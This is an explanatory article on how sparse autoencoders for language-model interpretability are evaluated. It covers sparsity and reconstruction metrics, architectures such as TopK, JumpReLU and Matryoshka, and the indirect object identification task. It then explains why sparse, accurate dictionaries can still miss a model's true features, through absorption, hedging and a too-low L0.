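# Evaluating sparse autoencoders against known mechanisms: the indirect object identification test and the limits of reconstruction error

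## Sparse autoencoders and the usual measures of their quality

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does from its internal computations. Researchers hope that the learned directions match the concepts the network uses, but in practice they have mostly judged autoencoders by how few directions each sum needs and how closely it reproduces the original vector. Anyone can compute both measures on any model, but it is harder to tell whether good values are evidence that the directions match the network's concepts.

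### Activations, neurons and directions

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a component called an MLP transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream. An activation is the vector the network computes at one point in this process for one token, such as one attention head's output. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used throughout this literature, the residual stream holds 768 numbers per token.

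An activation is hard to interpret one number, or neuron, at a time, because although some neurons have a clear meaning, many respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such a neuron polysemantic if changing its value also changes the model's behaviour on each of the concepts. Some coordinates of the residual stream are mixed in a similar way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that the coordinate that best tracked apostrophes carried different information at different activation strengths.

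Sparse autoencoders rest on two assumptions. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a feature (a property the network represents) corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the feature's strength is how far an activation extends along that direction. The evidence for this is decent but partial. Barez and colleagues allow that features may also correspond to low-dimensional curved surfaces, and they warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request may not be the model's only representation of refusal.

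The superposition hypothesis adds that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others, and a reading of one picks up a little of the rest. For example, three features could be represented in two dimensions by arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1 along the first arrow and −0.5 along the other two, and setting negative readings to zero gives the right answer. If all three are active with strength 1, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. Cunningham and colleagues base their method on this condition, reasoning that if activations are sparse sums of features,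 an algorithm that searches for sparse sums might find those features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the combined assumption as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where x is the activation, the f's are the feature directions, m is much larger than the number of dimensions, and nearly all the coefficients a are zero for any given token. A researcher sees only x. Both the directions and the coefficients are unknown.

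### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The basic autoencoder has two steps:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix E, adds a vector of offsets b, and applies the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one learned unit, called a latent, which is active when its entry is above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's column of D by that latent's entry, then adds the scaled columns and a constant vector c to produce the reconstruction x̂. The columns of D are called the dictionary, and there are many more of them than the activation has dimensions. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) used between 3,072 and 24,576 latents for GPT-2 Small, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used up to 16 million for GPT-4.

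Training adjusts E, b, D and c over a very large number of activations, a billion tokens' worth in the GPT-2 case, to make this loss small:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

Here M is the number of latents. Minimizing the squared error brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation. With this term alone, the autoencoder could use hundreds of latents at once and simply copy the activation in a different coordinate system. The second term, the L1 penalty, increases with the sum of the latents' strengths, so activating a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty. The designers would prefer to penalize the number of active latents, but that count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so they use the sum of the strengths instead.

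The L1 penalty has side effects. An autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction by halving every z and doubling every column of D, so the usual recipe fixes the columns at length 1. Shrinkage is harder to remove. The penalty is meant to determine which latents are active, but it also lowers their activations. Suppose that one latent with the right direction has to reproduce a strength a. The loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2, which is always too low. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the latent's activation is 0.9.

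### How the main architectures enforce sparsity

Much of the design work since 2023 has gone into removing that distortion. The ReLU autoencoder above, the common baseline, relies on the L1 penalty alone. It has no good way to turn off a latent that activates weakly when it should be inactive, because lowering the offset removes the false activations but also weakens the correct ones.

In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues split the encoder into two paths. One path determines which latents are on, and the other estimates their strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path. The two paths share most of their weights, so the design adds few parameters.

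A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest latents for each activation, setting the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents in advance. Gao and colleagues added a loss term to revive dead latents, which have stopped activating altogether. In their tests, up to 90% of latents died without such countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest autoencoder, which used them.

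BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch. It keeps the n × k largest latent values across n activations, so a complicated activation can use more latents than a simple one. In the test on GPT-2 Small, the number of latents per activation ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that the result for one token doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

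*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes the JumpReLU autoencoder, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The loss directly penalizes the number of active latents. Because the loss has no useful gradient with respect to the thresholds, training estimates how the average loss over many activations would change if a threshold moved slightly.

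In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) require the first few latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that contains them, and so on up to the full dictionary. They add up the errors, which pushes the early latents to stay general. In their language-model tests, they combined this method with the BatchTopK rule. In an ordinary autoencoder with 1,000 latents, they found a latent for female words and names that failed to activate on "Lily" because a separate "Lily" latent covered that case. They call this absorption, and a sparsity objective encourages it because only one latent is active instead of two.

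### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

L0 is the average number of latents active per activation, so a lower L0 means a sparser representation. It counts weakly and strongly active latents equally, which can inflate the figure for designs that leave many latents weakly active.

For fidelity, how well the reconstruction stands in for the original, the simplest measure is explained variance:

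explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation over the dataset. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the mean every time. Some papers report the fraction on the right instead, under the names normalised squared error or fraction of variance unexplained.

Squared error treats all directions alike, and the rest of the network may not. A small error in a direction that later layers depend on can do more damage than a large one elsewhere. Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and measure its cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss recovered puts the result on a scale:

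loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − clean loss) / (loss with ablation − clean loss)

The clean loss is the unmodified model's loss. Ablation destroys the activation, in the original definition by replacing it with zeros. If the clean loss is 3.0, the ablated loss is 5.0 and the loss with reconstructions is 3.2, then ablation raises the loss by 2.0 and the reconstruction raises it by only 0.2. The reconstruction therefore recovers 90% of the loss.

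The 90% score depends on using zero ablation, with its loss of 5.0, as the baseline. A vector of zeros can be unlike anything the later layers ever receive, so the model may do badly on it for reasons that have little to do with lost information. Mean ablation uses the average activation instead, which removes what is specific to the prompt and keeps what all prompts share. If the loss under mean ablation in the same example is 3.5, the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.2, compared with 0.5 for mean ablation, and so recovers 60%. An "autoencoder" that ignored its input and always returned the mean would score 0% against the mean baseline, as it should, but 75% against the zero baseline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues make this argument in the appendix to the Gated paper, though they use zero ablation in the main text to match earlier work.

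The losses listed in the same appendix show how much the denominator can vary. At layer 20 of Google's Gemma-7B, zeroing the residual stream raises the loss from 2.54 to 19.59, while zeroing the attention output raises it only to 2.57. A reconstruction that raises the loss by 0.01 would thus recover 99.9% at the first site and about 67% at the second. Gao and colleagues encountered the problem when the denominator was large. Their 16-million-latent autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the zero-ablation measure, yet with the reconstructions inserted, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They proposed this compute equivalent as the more natural measure, while others now report the increase in loss itself.

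Mean ablation can also fail as a baseline. At one attention site in layer 27 of Gemma-7B it lowered the loss, probably because the evaluation text differed from Gemma's training data, which makes the ratio meaningless there. The choice of baseline matters less for comparing autoencoders than for interpreting the percentage itself. At a given site, the two versions of loss recovered and the raw increase in loss are rescalings of one another, so they rank autoencoders in the same order as long as mean ablation raises the loss.

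### The sparsity–fidelity curve

L0 and fidelity mean little separately, because an autoencoder with no active latents is perfectly sparse and one with no sparsity constraint can reconstruct almost anything. To compare designs, a researcher fixes the architecture and dictionary size, trains several autoencoders that differ only in λ (or in k), and plots fidelity against L0. The points form a curve showing the fidelity that the design achieves at different levels of sparsity. If one architecture's curve lies above another's throughout, it gives better fidelity at every level of sparsity, which is called a Pareto improvement.

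Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had plotted the trade-off for ReLU autoencoders in 2023, and over the following year plotting it became the standard way to argue for a new design. The main result of the Gated paper was comparable fidelity with about half as many active latents. The JumpReLU paper drew curves for three layers and three sites of Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of 131,000 latents. In late 2024, the BatchTopK paper argued for its design using reconstruction and sparsity alone, and Bussmann and colleagues say there that they did not directly assess whether people could interpret the latents. The curve is attractive because it needs no labels or human raters.

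A fair comparison of these curves has to account for dictionary size, training compute and L0. Larger dictionaries reconstruct better, all else equal, and designs differ in how much compute they take to train, so the baseline in the Gated SAE paper had a 50% larger dictionary to compensate. Bussmann and colleagues object that a JumpReLU autoencoder's L0 is set only indirectly, by tuning λ, so earlier comparisons were between autoencoders of noticeably different sparsity. This is less of an obstacle than they suggest, since *Jumping Ahead* already describes a variant of the loss that steers L0 towards a chosen target. Squared error and the effect on the model's predictions can also rank autoencoders differently. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower squared error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level tested, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at the sparsest level, k = 16.

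A point on the usual curve of reconstruction error against sparsity reflects both the quality of the dictionary and how well the encoder selects from it, but only the dictionary is meant to represent the network's features. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* reports an experiment that kept the trained dictionaries and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best sparse sum. With only 10 active latents, dictionaries from baseline autoencoders trained at an L0 (average number of active latents) near 100 gave better reconstructions than dictionaries trained at an L0 of about 10.

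Matryoshka autoencoders do slightly worse on the curve. Their designers accept this because absorption falls, and they call sparsity "only an imperfect proxy for interpretability". If they are right, the autoencoder that does best on the curve is not always the best one overall.

### Activation patching

Loss recovered measures the effect of replacing every activation at a site with its reconstruction. Researchers use activation patching to find out what a particular activation, or part of one, contributes to a particular answer. They run the model on one prompt and store an activation. They then run it on a second prompt that differs in a single respect, replace the new activation with the stored one, and run the remaining layers. If the answer moves towards the answer to the first prompt, the activation carried the information that differed. Unlike a correlation between an activation and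 a word in the text, this result is evidence that the activation affects the answer.

The same procedure works for latents. Cunningham and colleagues tried it on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. They changed that name to make a second prompt, encoded the activations from both, and edited the original activation x along a chosen set of latents:

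x′ = x + Σ (zᵢ* − zᵢ)dᵢ

Here zᵢ* is the strength of latent i on the changed prompt, zᵢ is its strength on the original, and dᵢ is its column in the dictionary. The edit adds only differences, so whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in place. They measured how far the model's predictions remained from those on the changed prompt. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, a small open model, patching latents brought the predictions equally close with fewer and smaller edits than patching principal components, the directions of greatest variance in the data. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

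This comparison is better evidence than a reconstruction score because it shows that the latents affect an answer. But it measures them only against principal components, which nobody expects to be the network's own units. The latents that beat this baseline were the best of those a search procedure had ranked by their effect on 50 examples of the task. The comparison doesn't establish whether each latent matches something the model represents separately or whether several together happen to span the right change.

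### What the scores leave out

Cunningham and colleagues formally define the method's goal as a dictionary that contains, for every feature direction f the network uses, some d close to f. But the loss depends only on x, x̂ and z. L0 and explained variance are computed from these same quantities, and loss recovered adds the model's predictions, but none of them compares d with f. Two dictionaries that reconstruct equally well with equally few active latents get the same scores even if only one matches the network's features. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an autoencoder with unlimited latents assigns one to every point in activation space. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent, which is the best possible trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, without finding any structure.

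Human judgement fills some of the gap. For the Gated paper, raters examined 342 latents from two models, mostly without knowing which architecture each came from, and found the two designs about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues caution that a latent a person can describe may be only weakly related to the directions that matter causally in the model. They reach much the same view in the JumpReLU paper, which uses ratings from people and from a language model, and write that the principled evaluation of sparse autoencoders "is still in its infancy".

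A direct test would compare the dictionary with the model's actual features, but nobody has a list of those features for a language model trained on ordinary text.

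## Theory: why a sparse and accurate reconstruction need not use the model's own features

Without a list of the model's features, researchers have to infer that a dictionary matches them from its sparsity and reconstruction scores. This inference holds only if a reconstruction with a small error preserves what the model does with the activation, no other dictionary can reconstruct the activations as well with as few latents, and the training loss is lowest at the true features. All three conditions can fail, though some of the failures are better established than others.

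### Errors of equal size with unequal effects

An error's effect on the model's output depends on its direction as well as its length. For a small error vector e = x − x̂,

change in output ≈ ½ eᵀFe

The change here is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The matrix F gives the output's sensitivity to each direction. Suppose an activation has two dimensions and the output is 100 times as sensitive to the first as to the second. An error of length 0.1 along the first dimension then changes the output 100 times as much as an error of the same length along the second. Both errors add 0.01 to the squared error, so training on squared error does not steer errors away from the sensitive direction.

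In March 2024, the researcher Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with their sparse autoencoder reconstructions and, separately, with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more, and Gurnee called their errors pathological.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced this result but found a problem with the comparison. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, while Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. Much of a random error therefore falls where activations hardly vary, and the model may be insensitive there. For a more realistic baseline, Lee and Heimersheim generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and took the direction of the error from the difference between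 them. They also tried differences between two real activations. Over about 2 million tokens of web text, errors along these directions generally had effects much closer to those of the autoencoder's errors. The effects were nearly the same at layer 6, but results at other layers varied considerably. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites this work as showing that Gurnee's effect disappears, which is too strong given the variation between layers.

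Lee and Heimersheim's realistic errors, a better baseline, changed GPT-2 Small's output more than uniformly random errors of the same length. This supports the premise behind Gurnee's conclusion, that equal squared errors can have unequal effects. But it undermines the conclusion itself, because there is now much less reason to think that an autoencoder's errors are worse than other errors that resemble differences between activations.

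The errors are still far from random. Engels and colleagues found that, for autoencoders on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, a linear map from the original activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder. This suggests that the dictionaries mostly miss some large subspaces. Larger autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. But when they tested the linearly predictable part of the error and the remainder separately, each raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

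*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations gradually towards a target and recorded where the model's response changed sharply. When the target was a reconstruction of a real activation, the model mostly responded as it did to the real one, but slightly less.

More simply, explained variance can diverge from the effect on the output because it measures squared error relative to the variance of the activations. If one model's activations have variance 10 and the squared error is 2, the score is 80%. If a larger model's activations have variance 40 and the error is 4, the score is 90% even though the error has doubled. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an unreviewed research log, reports that in middle layers at fixed sparsity, explained variance rose with model size while the reconstructions preserved the models' behaviour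 less well. The log does not claim to have found a general scaling law.

### Training on the model's output

If squared error is the wrong target, one remedy is to train the autoencoder on the model's output instead. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) inserted the reconstruction into GPT-2 Small during training and ran the remaining layers. They kept the sparsity penalty but replaced the squared error in the loss with the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the model's original ones. At layer 6, an autoencoder trained this way raised the model's loss by 0.144 with an average of 27.5 active latents. An ordinary autoencoder used 69.4 for almost the same increase, 0.145.

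However, the activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with the ordinary autoencoder. The model may have reached similar predictions in a different way, in which case the latents would describe a computation that the unmodified model doesn't perform. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues added the squared error at every later layer to the training loss. The resulting autoencoder used 36.8 active latents, raised the model's loss by 0.125, and had errors in later layers close to those of the ordinary one. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

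Lee and Heimersheim then tested whether the model was especially sensitive to the directions of the end-to-end latents. They pushed activations along individual latents that were inactive on the given text and measured the change in output. At similar L0, latents from purely end-to-end training had the smallest effect of the three kinds. Those trained with the extra terms for later layers had less effect than ordinary latents when the push was short, but the difference shrank as the push got longer. Lee and Heimersheim caution that comparing at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end autoencoders preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0. Still, the result casts some doubt on the view that a better match to the output means a better set of features. Braun and colleagues had also found that purely end-to-end training does not reliably produce the same latents from different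 random seeds, so matching the output does not determine the dictionary either.

### Different dictionaries with equally good scores

Even perfect reconstruction would not determine the dictionary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) show this in an appendix to *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In this task, GPT-2 Small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They describe each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object's name (IO, here Mary), the subject's name (S, John) and the order of the two (Pos). The order is ABB if the indirect object comes first, as in this example, and BAB if the subject does.

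Suppose that an attention head's output is approximately a constant plus one vector per attribute:

x ≈ io_Mary + s_John + pos_ABB

With a list of 216 names, this dictionary has 216 + 216 + 2 = 434 latents, and three are active on each prompt. To change the indirect object from Mary to Alex, a researcher subtracts io_Mary and adds io_Alex.

Now split the vector for the order between the two names:

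io_Mary,ABB = io_Mary + ½ pos_ABB

s_John,ABB = s_John + ½ pos_ABB

These two vectors add up to exactly the same reconstruction, and this holds for every other prompt. The new dictionary needs only two active latents where the original needed three, so it does better on the sparsity–fidelity curve. But it no longer has a separate latent for the order, so changing the order means replacing both name latents. When Makelov and colleagues computed dictionaries of both kinds from GPT-2 Small's activations, the reconstructions were nearly the same. For each type of attention head and activation, one dictionary's reconstructions explained on average at least 91% of the variance in the other's.

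A dictionary could also represent each name as a vector for its typical gender plus a correction for the particular name. This might even be closer to what the model does, although Makelov and colleagues saw no additional benefit when they tried it. But the correction can be hard to recognize. If the gender vector has length 2 and Mary's correction has length 1 at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the correction and the full vector for Mary is only 1/√5, or about 0.45. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Someone looking for io_Mary in this dictionary could easily conclude that it had no latent for Mary, although the correction is active exactly when the indirect object is Mary.

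Latents can also stand for overlapping pairs of names. With just Mary, John and Alex, whose vectors are m, j and a, take these three latents:

Mary-or-John = ½(m + j − a)

John-or-Alex = ½(j + a − m)

Alex-or-Mary = ½(a + m − j)

Adding the two latents that include Mary gives m exactly, and the other names work the same way. No single latent means Mary, and if the names are equally common, the name is Mary only half the time when either of her latents is active. For longer lists, Makelov and colleagues imagine the names arranged in a circle, with a latent for each neighbouring pair. A search for a single latent per name would fail, but a researcher could still edit a name by replacing a few latents. They report that the autoencoders they trained on this task resembled this arrangement of small, overlapping groups of names more than any other candidate.

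Their worst case is a dictionary with one latent for every combination of IO, S and Pos. With 216 names, there are 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 combinations, since the two names must differ. Only one latent is active at a time. Each latent can be the average activation for its combination, which is the best estimate from the three attributes alone, so the squared error is no higher than for any of the other dictionaries. No dictionary could do better on both sparsity and squared error without using further information about the prompt.

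This dictionary is useless for editing one attribute alone. Changing Mary to Alex means replacing the only active latent, which also carries the information about John and the order. The problem shows in precision and recall, the usual scores for a latent's meaning. The latent for Mary, John and ABB has perfect precision as a detector of Mary, because Mary is the indirect object whenever it is active. But its recall, the share of Mary prompts on which it is active, is 1 in 430 if all combinations are equally common.

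| Dictionary, with 216 names | Latents | Active per prompt | To change one name | To change the order |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| One latent per attribute value | 434 | 3 | Replace 1 | Replace 1 |
| Names merged with order | 864 | 2 | Replace 1 | Replace 2 |
| Gender plus name correction | 438 | 5 | Replace 1 or 2 | Replace 1 |
| Overlapping pairs of names | 434 | 5 | Replace 1 or 2 | Replace 1 |
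| One latent per combination | 92,880 | 1 | Replace everything | Replace everything |

Ranking by L0 almost reverses the ranking by usefulness. The autoencoders that Makelov and colleagues used for their main runs had 1,024 latents, too few to have one for every combination, but an autoencoder of that size can still have latents for the most common combinations.

Makelov and colleagues address this problem by not requiring a dictionary to contain particular directions. They test whether its latents can be used to reconstruct the activations, edit one attribute at a time and interpret the result. This is sensible, because some differences between dictionaries have no practical effect. For example, adding any vector v to every IO latent and subtracting it from every S latent leaves every reconstruction unchanged, because each prompt has exactly one name in each role. It also leaves every edit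 unchanged, because io_Alex − io_Mary stays the same. But a test of usefulness can't show which of several useful dictionaries the model itself uses. A dictionary with gender latents and one without might both pass, although only one can correctly describe how the model represents names.

### When the true dictionary is identifiable

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) summarizes the main mathematical results on this uniqueness problem. One of them, a 2003 theorem by David Donoho and Michael Elad, applies when the dictionary is already known. It uses the dictionary's mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions. If a sum has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active directions, every other sum for that activation has more active directions. This limit falls as μ rises, so the sums must be sparser when the directions overlap more. For three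 directions set 120 degrees apart in a plane, μ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the theorem covers only sums with one active direction. A sum with two may not be the sparsest. For example, f₁ + f₂ equals −f₃, which has one active direction, if negative coefficients are allowed.

An autoencoder also has to find the directions. In 2012, Spielman and colleagues gave algorithms that, under suitable conditions, exactly recover a complete dictionary, which has as many directions as dimensions. Sparse autoencoders use dictionaries with many more directions than dimensions. For these, Wu and Yu proved in 2018 that the true dictionary can be locally identifiable if the number of active directions is at most on the order of 1/μ². Local identifiability means that no nearby dictionary does as well by the sparsity criterion, but a very different one might do better.

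Results like these usually assume that features become active more or less independently and vary enough for their contributions to be told apart. The IOI prompts break this assumption because each has exactly one indirect object and one subject, and that regularity allows v to move between the two sets of latents. Ordinary text also has many features that occur together or exclude each other. The theorems show that sparsity can be enough to identify the features, but they don't establish this for the activations of a language model.

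### Absorption

Dependence between features can also make the training loss lower for the wrong latents than for the right ones. The best-known case is absorption, as with the "Lily" latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) described this effect, which arises when one feature implies another. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses the example of US cities.

Let f₁ be the general feature (a US city) and f₂ the specific one (New York). The two are at right angles, and each has strength 1 when present. On the token "New York", an autoencoder with one latent for each feature has two active latents, whose strengths add up to 2. The autoencoder could instead point the second latent along f₁ + f₂ and turn the first one off for New York. The reconstruction is still perfect, but only one latent is active, with strength √2, so both the number of active latents and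 the L1 penalty fall. The first latent is still active for other US cities.

The error is hard to see in the dictionary alone. The first latent still points exactly along f₁, so it would pass a comparison of directions. But the encoder now contains an exception for New York, so a user who relied on this latent to find mentions of US cities would miss mentions of New York.

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, because there are more latents specific enough to fire in place of the general ones. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption, but according to Chanin and colleagues they introduce another problem, which affects autoencoders with too few latents.

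### Hedging

If an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features, some features have no latent of their own. Ideally, the existing latents would not represent any part of these missing features. But a latent can often lower the squared error by including part of a missing feature that is correlated with its own, a problem called hedging.

The simplest case has one latent and two perpendicular features, where f₂ occurs only with f₁. Suppose f₁ is present alone in 30% of activations and both features are present in 10%, always with strength 1. A latent that points exactly along f₁ reconstructs the first group perfectly and misses f₂ in the second, for an average squared error of 0.10. The best direction is about 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂, which reduces the error to about 0.07. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't favor the pure latent, because the mixed one is active on the same activations.

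Chanin and colleagues trained small autoencoders on several such cases. When the two features were independent, the latent learned f₁ correctly, though the decoder's constant vector picked up some of f₂. When the features were positively correlated but each could occur alone, a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented mixing. When f₂ was less likely in the presence of f₁, the latent took on a negative amount of f₂, and a stronger penalty made no difference. When given one latent per feature, the autoencoders learned the correlated and anti-correlated features correctly.

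Adding latents solves the problem in these small cases, but a language model may have more features than any practical autoencoder has latents, and where one feature implies another, a larger dictionary replaces hedging with absorption. To test whether hedging occurs in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. For comparison, they trained copies without the extra latents on the same text. If an old latent had contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent, and so change along the new latent's direction. On Gemma 2 2B, the old latents moved more along the new directions than along random ones at every dictionary size tested, from 128 to 65,536. The effect was much larger at 4,096 latents and below.

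This fits the hedging account, but the comparison with random directions has a weakness like the one in Gurnee's experiment. Training probably moves latents mostly along directions in which activations vary a lot, and new latents are likely to point along those directions too, so some of the overlap could arise without hedging. The sharp fall with dictionary size is better evidence, since the hedging account predicts it.

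### Too few active latents

An autoencoder with enough latents can still learn the wrong features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Most papers treat L0, the average number of latents active per input, as a free choice along the trade-off curve between sparsity and reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of the model's own features active per input, and that below it, mixing features within a latent lowers the loss.

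Their example again uses two perpendicular features of strength 1. In 40% of activations only f₁ is active, in 40% both are, and in the remaining 20% neither is. The autoencoder has two latents but can activate only one at a time. If the latents are exactly f₁ and f₂, it reconstructs the first group perfectly and misses one feature in the second, so the average squared error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Now turn the first latent towards f₂, so that it points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂. The error rises from 0 to 0.308 when f₁ is alone, but falls from 1 to 0.077 when both features are active. The average is

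0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154

The mixed latent has less than half the error of the correct one.

In this calculation the second latent stays at f₂, but the loss falls further if it can move too. With one latent along f₁ and the other along f₁ + f₂, the autoencoder reconstructs every input perfectly with one latent active. This is the absorption solution, and also a small version of the dictionary with one latent per combination.

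Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for TopK autoencoders. If some activations contain more features than the autoencoder can activate, a small amount of mixing lowers the expected squared error, so training that started from the correct dictionary would move away from it. The proof is for a simplified autoencoder with no offsets, in which the encoder and decoder share the same directions. It predicts some positive mixing for any two features that occur together when one is left out, but in their experiments, which used autoencoders with offsets, uncorrelated features did not mix and anti-correlated features mixed negatively. The theorem supports the main claim but doesn't fully explain how the trained autoencoders mixed features.

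In one of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, a 20-dimensional space contained five features, with two active on average. They started an autoencoder at the correct dictionary but set its L0 to 1.8, and training still mixed the correlated features. A larger test used 50 features, with 11 active on average. Autoencoders trained with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others mixed features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected.

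They then compared trained autoencoders with one they had built from the true features, limiting both to the same number of active latents. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, and the one built from the true features had 4.88. The trained autoencoders had lower error at every L0 below the true value of 11, even where their latents barely resembled the true features. A researcher who compared the autoencoders by their trade-off between sparsity and error over that range would therefore reject the correct one.

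The correct dictionary needs 11 active latents, so comparing it at five puts it at a disadvantage. If the right L0 is known, the curve does no harm in this experiment, because the autoencoder with the lowest error at that L0 also has the right features. But a reconstruction curve for a language model doesn't identify the right L0. Published comparisons often use L0 values well under 100, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that about 200 to 250 would be right for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 32,768 latents.

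The estimate comes from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions are more similar, and in the experiments with known features the average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma and Llama models, it rose sharply when L0 was too low, and labelled concepts were best detected from a few latents at the L0 just before this rise. But some curves were nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the authors recommend the measure for ruling out values that are clearly too low. They also suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

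Rajamanoharan and colleagues got better reconstructions with 10 active latents from dictionaries trained at a much higher L0. This agrees with the advice to avoid a very low L0 in training, but it fits less well with the explanation that dictionaries trained at low L0 are worse because they are better adapted to reconstructing with few latents. In a real language model, the difficulty of training very sparse autoencoders may matter as much as the incentive to mix features.

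If so, it could help to start training with a higher L0 and then lower it. In the test with 50 features, autoencoders whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training still learned the correct features, while those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. Some JumpReLU autoencoders also settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty settings, at least on the synthetic data.

### Description length as a replacement for L0

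Another way to repair the objective is to change how it measures simplicity. L0 counts the active latents but not how many were available. In 2024, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed judging sparse autoencoders by minimum description length, which favours the dictionary that encodes the data in the fewest bits. The total includes the bits needed to describe the dictionary, the active latents and their strengths, and the remaining error.

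The IOI dictionaries show why description length is an attractive measure. Suppose that latents are either on or off and that all combinations are equally common. Identifying one latent out of 92,880 takes log₂ 92,880, or about 16.5 bits. Identifying the IO name, the S name and the order separately takes about 7.75 + 7.75 + 1 bits, which is also 16.5. The dictionary of combinations looked three times as sparse by L0, but it saves no bits per prompt. Sending the dictionary itself takes 92,880 vectors instead of 434, about 214 times as many. The dictionary that did best on L0 is therefore by far the worst on description length, unless there is so much data that the dictionary's size hardly matters.

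The same calculation barely separates the more plausible candidates. The version with gender latents has only four more vectors than the version without them, and a good code wouldn't need extra bits for the gender after specifying the name. Using description length also doesn't necessarily remove the incentive for absorption. If a general feature is active for 40% of tokens, a separate code for its latent takes about 0.97 bits per token. If a specific latent replaces the general one in a quarter of those cases, the general latent is active for only 30% of tokens, and its code takes 0.88 bits. The absorbing dictionary has the same number of vectors and a slightly shorter code.

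Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that the method can't be used to choose L0, because it requires dictionaries that reconstruct almost equally well, and for a given number of latents the reconstruction error changes with L0.

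## Building a reference answer for the indirect object identification task

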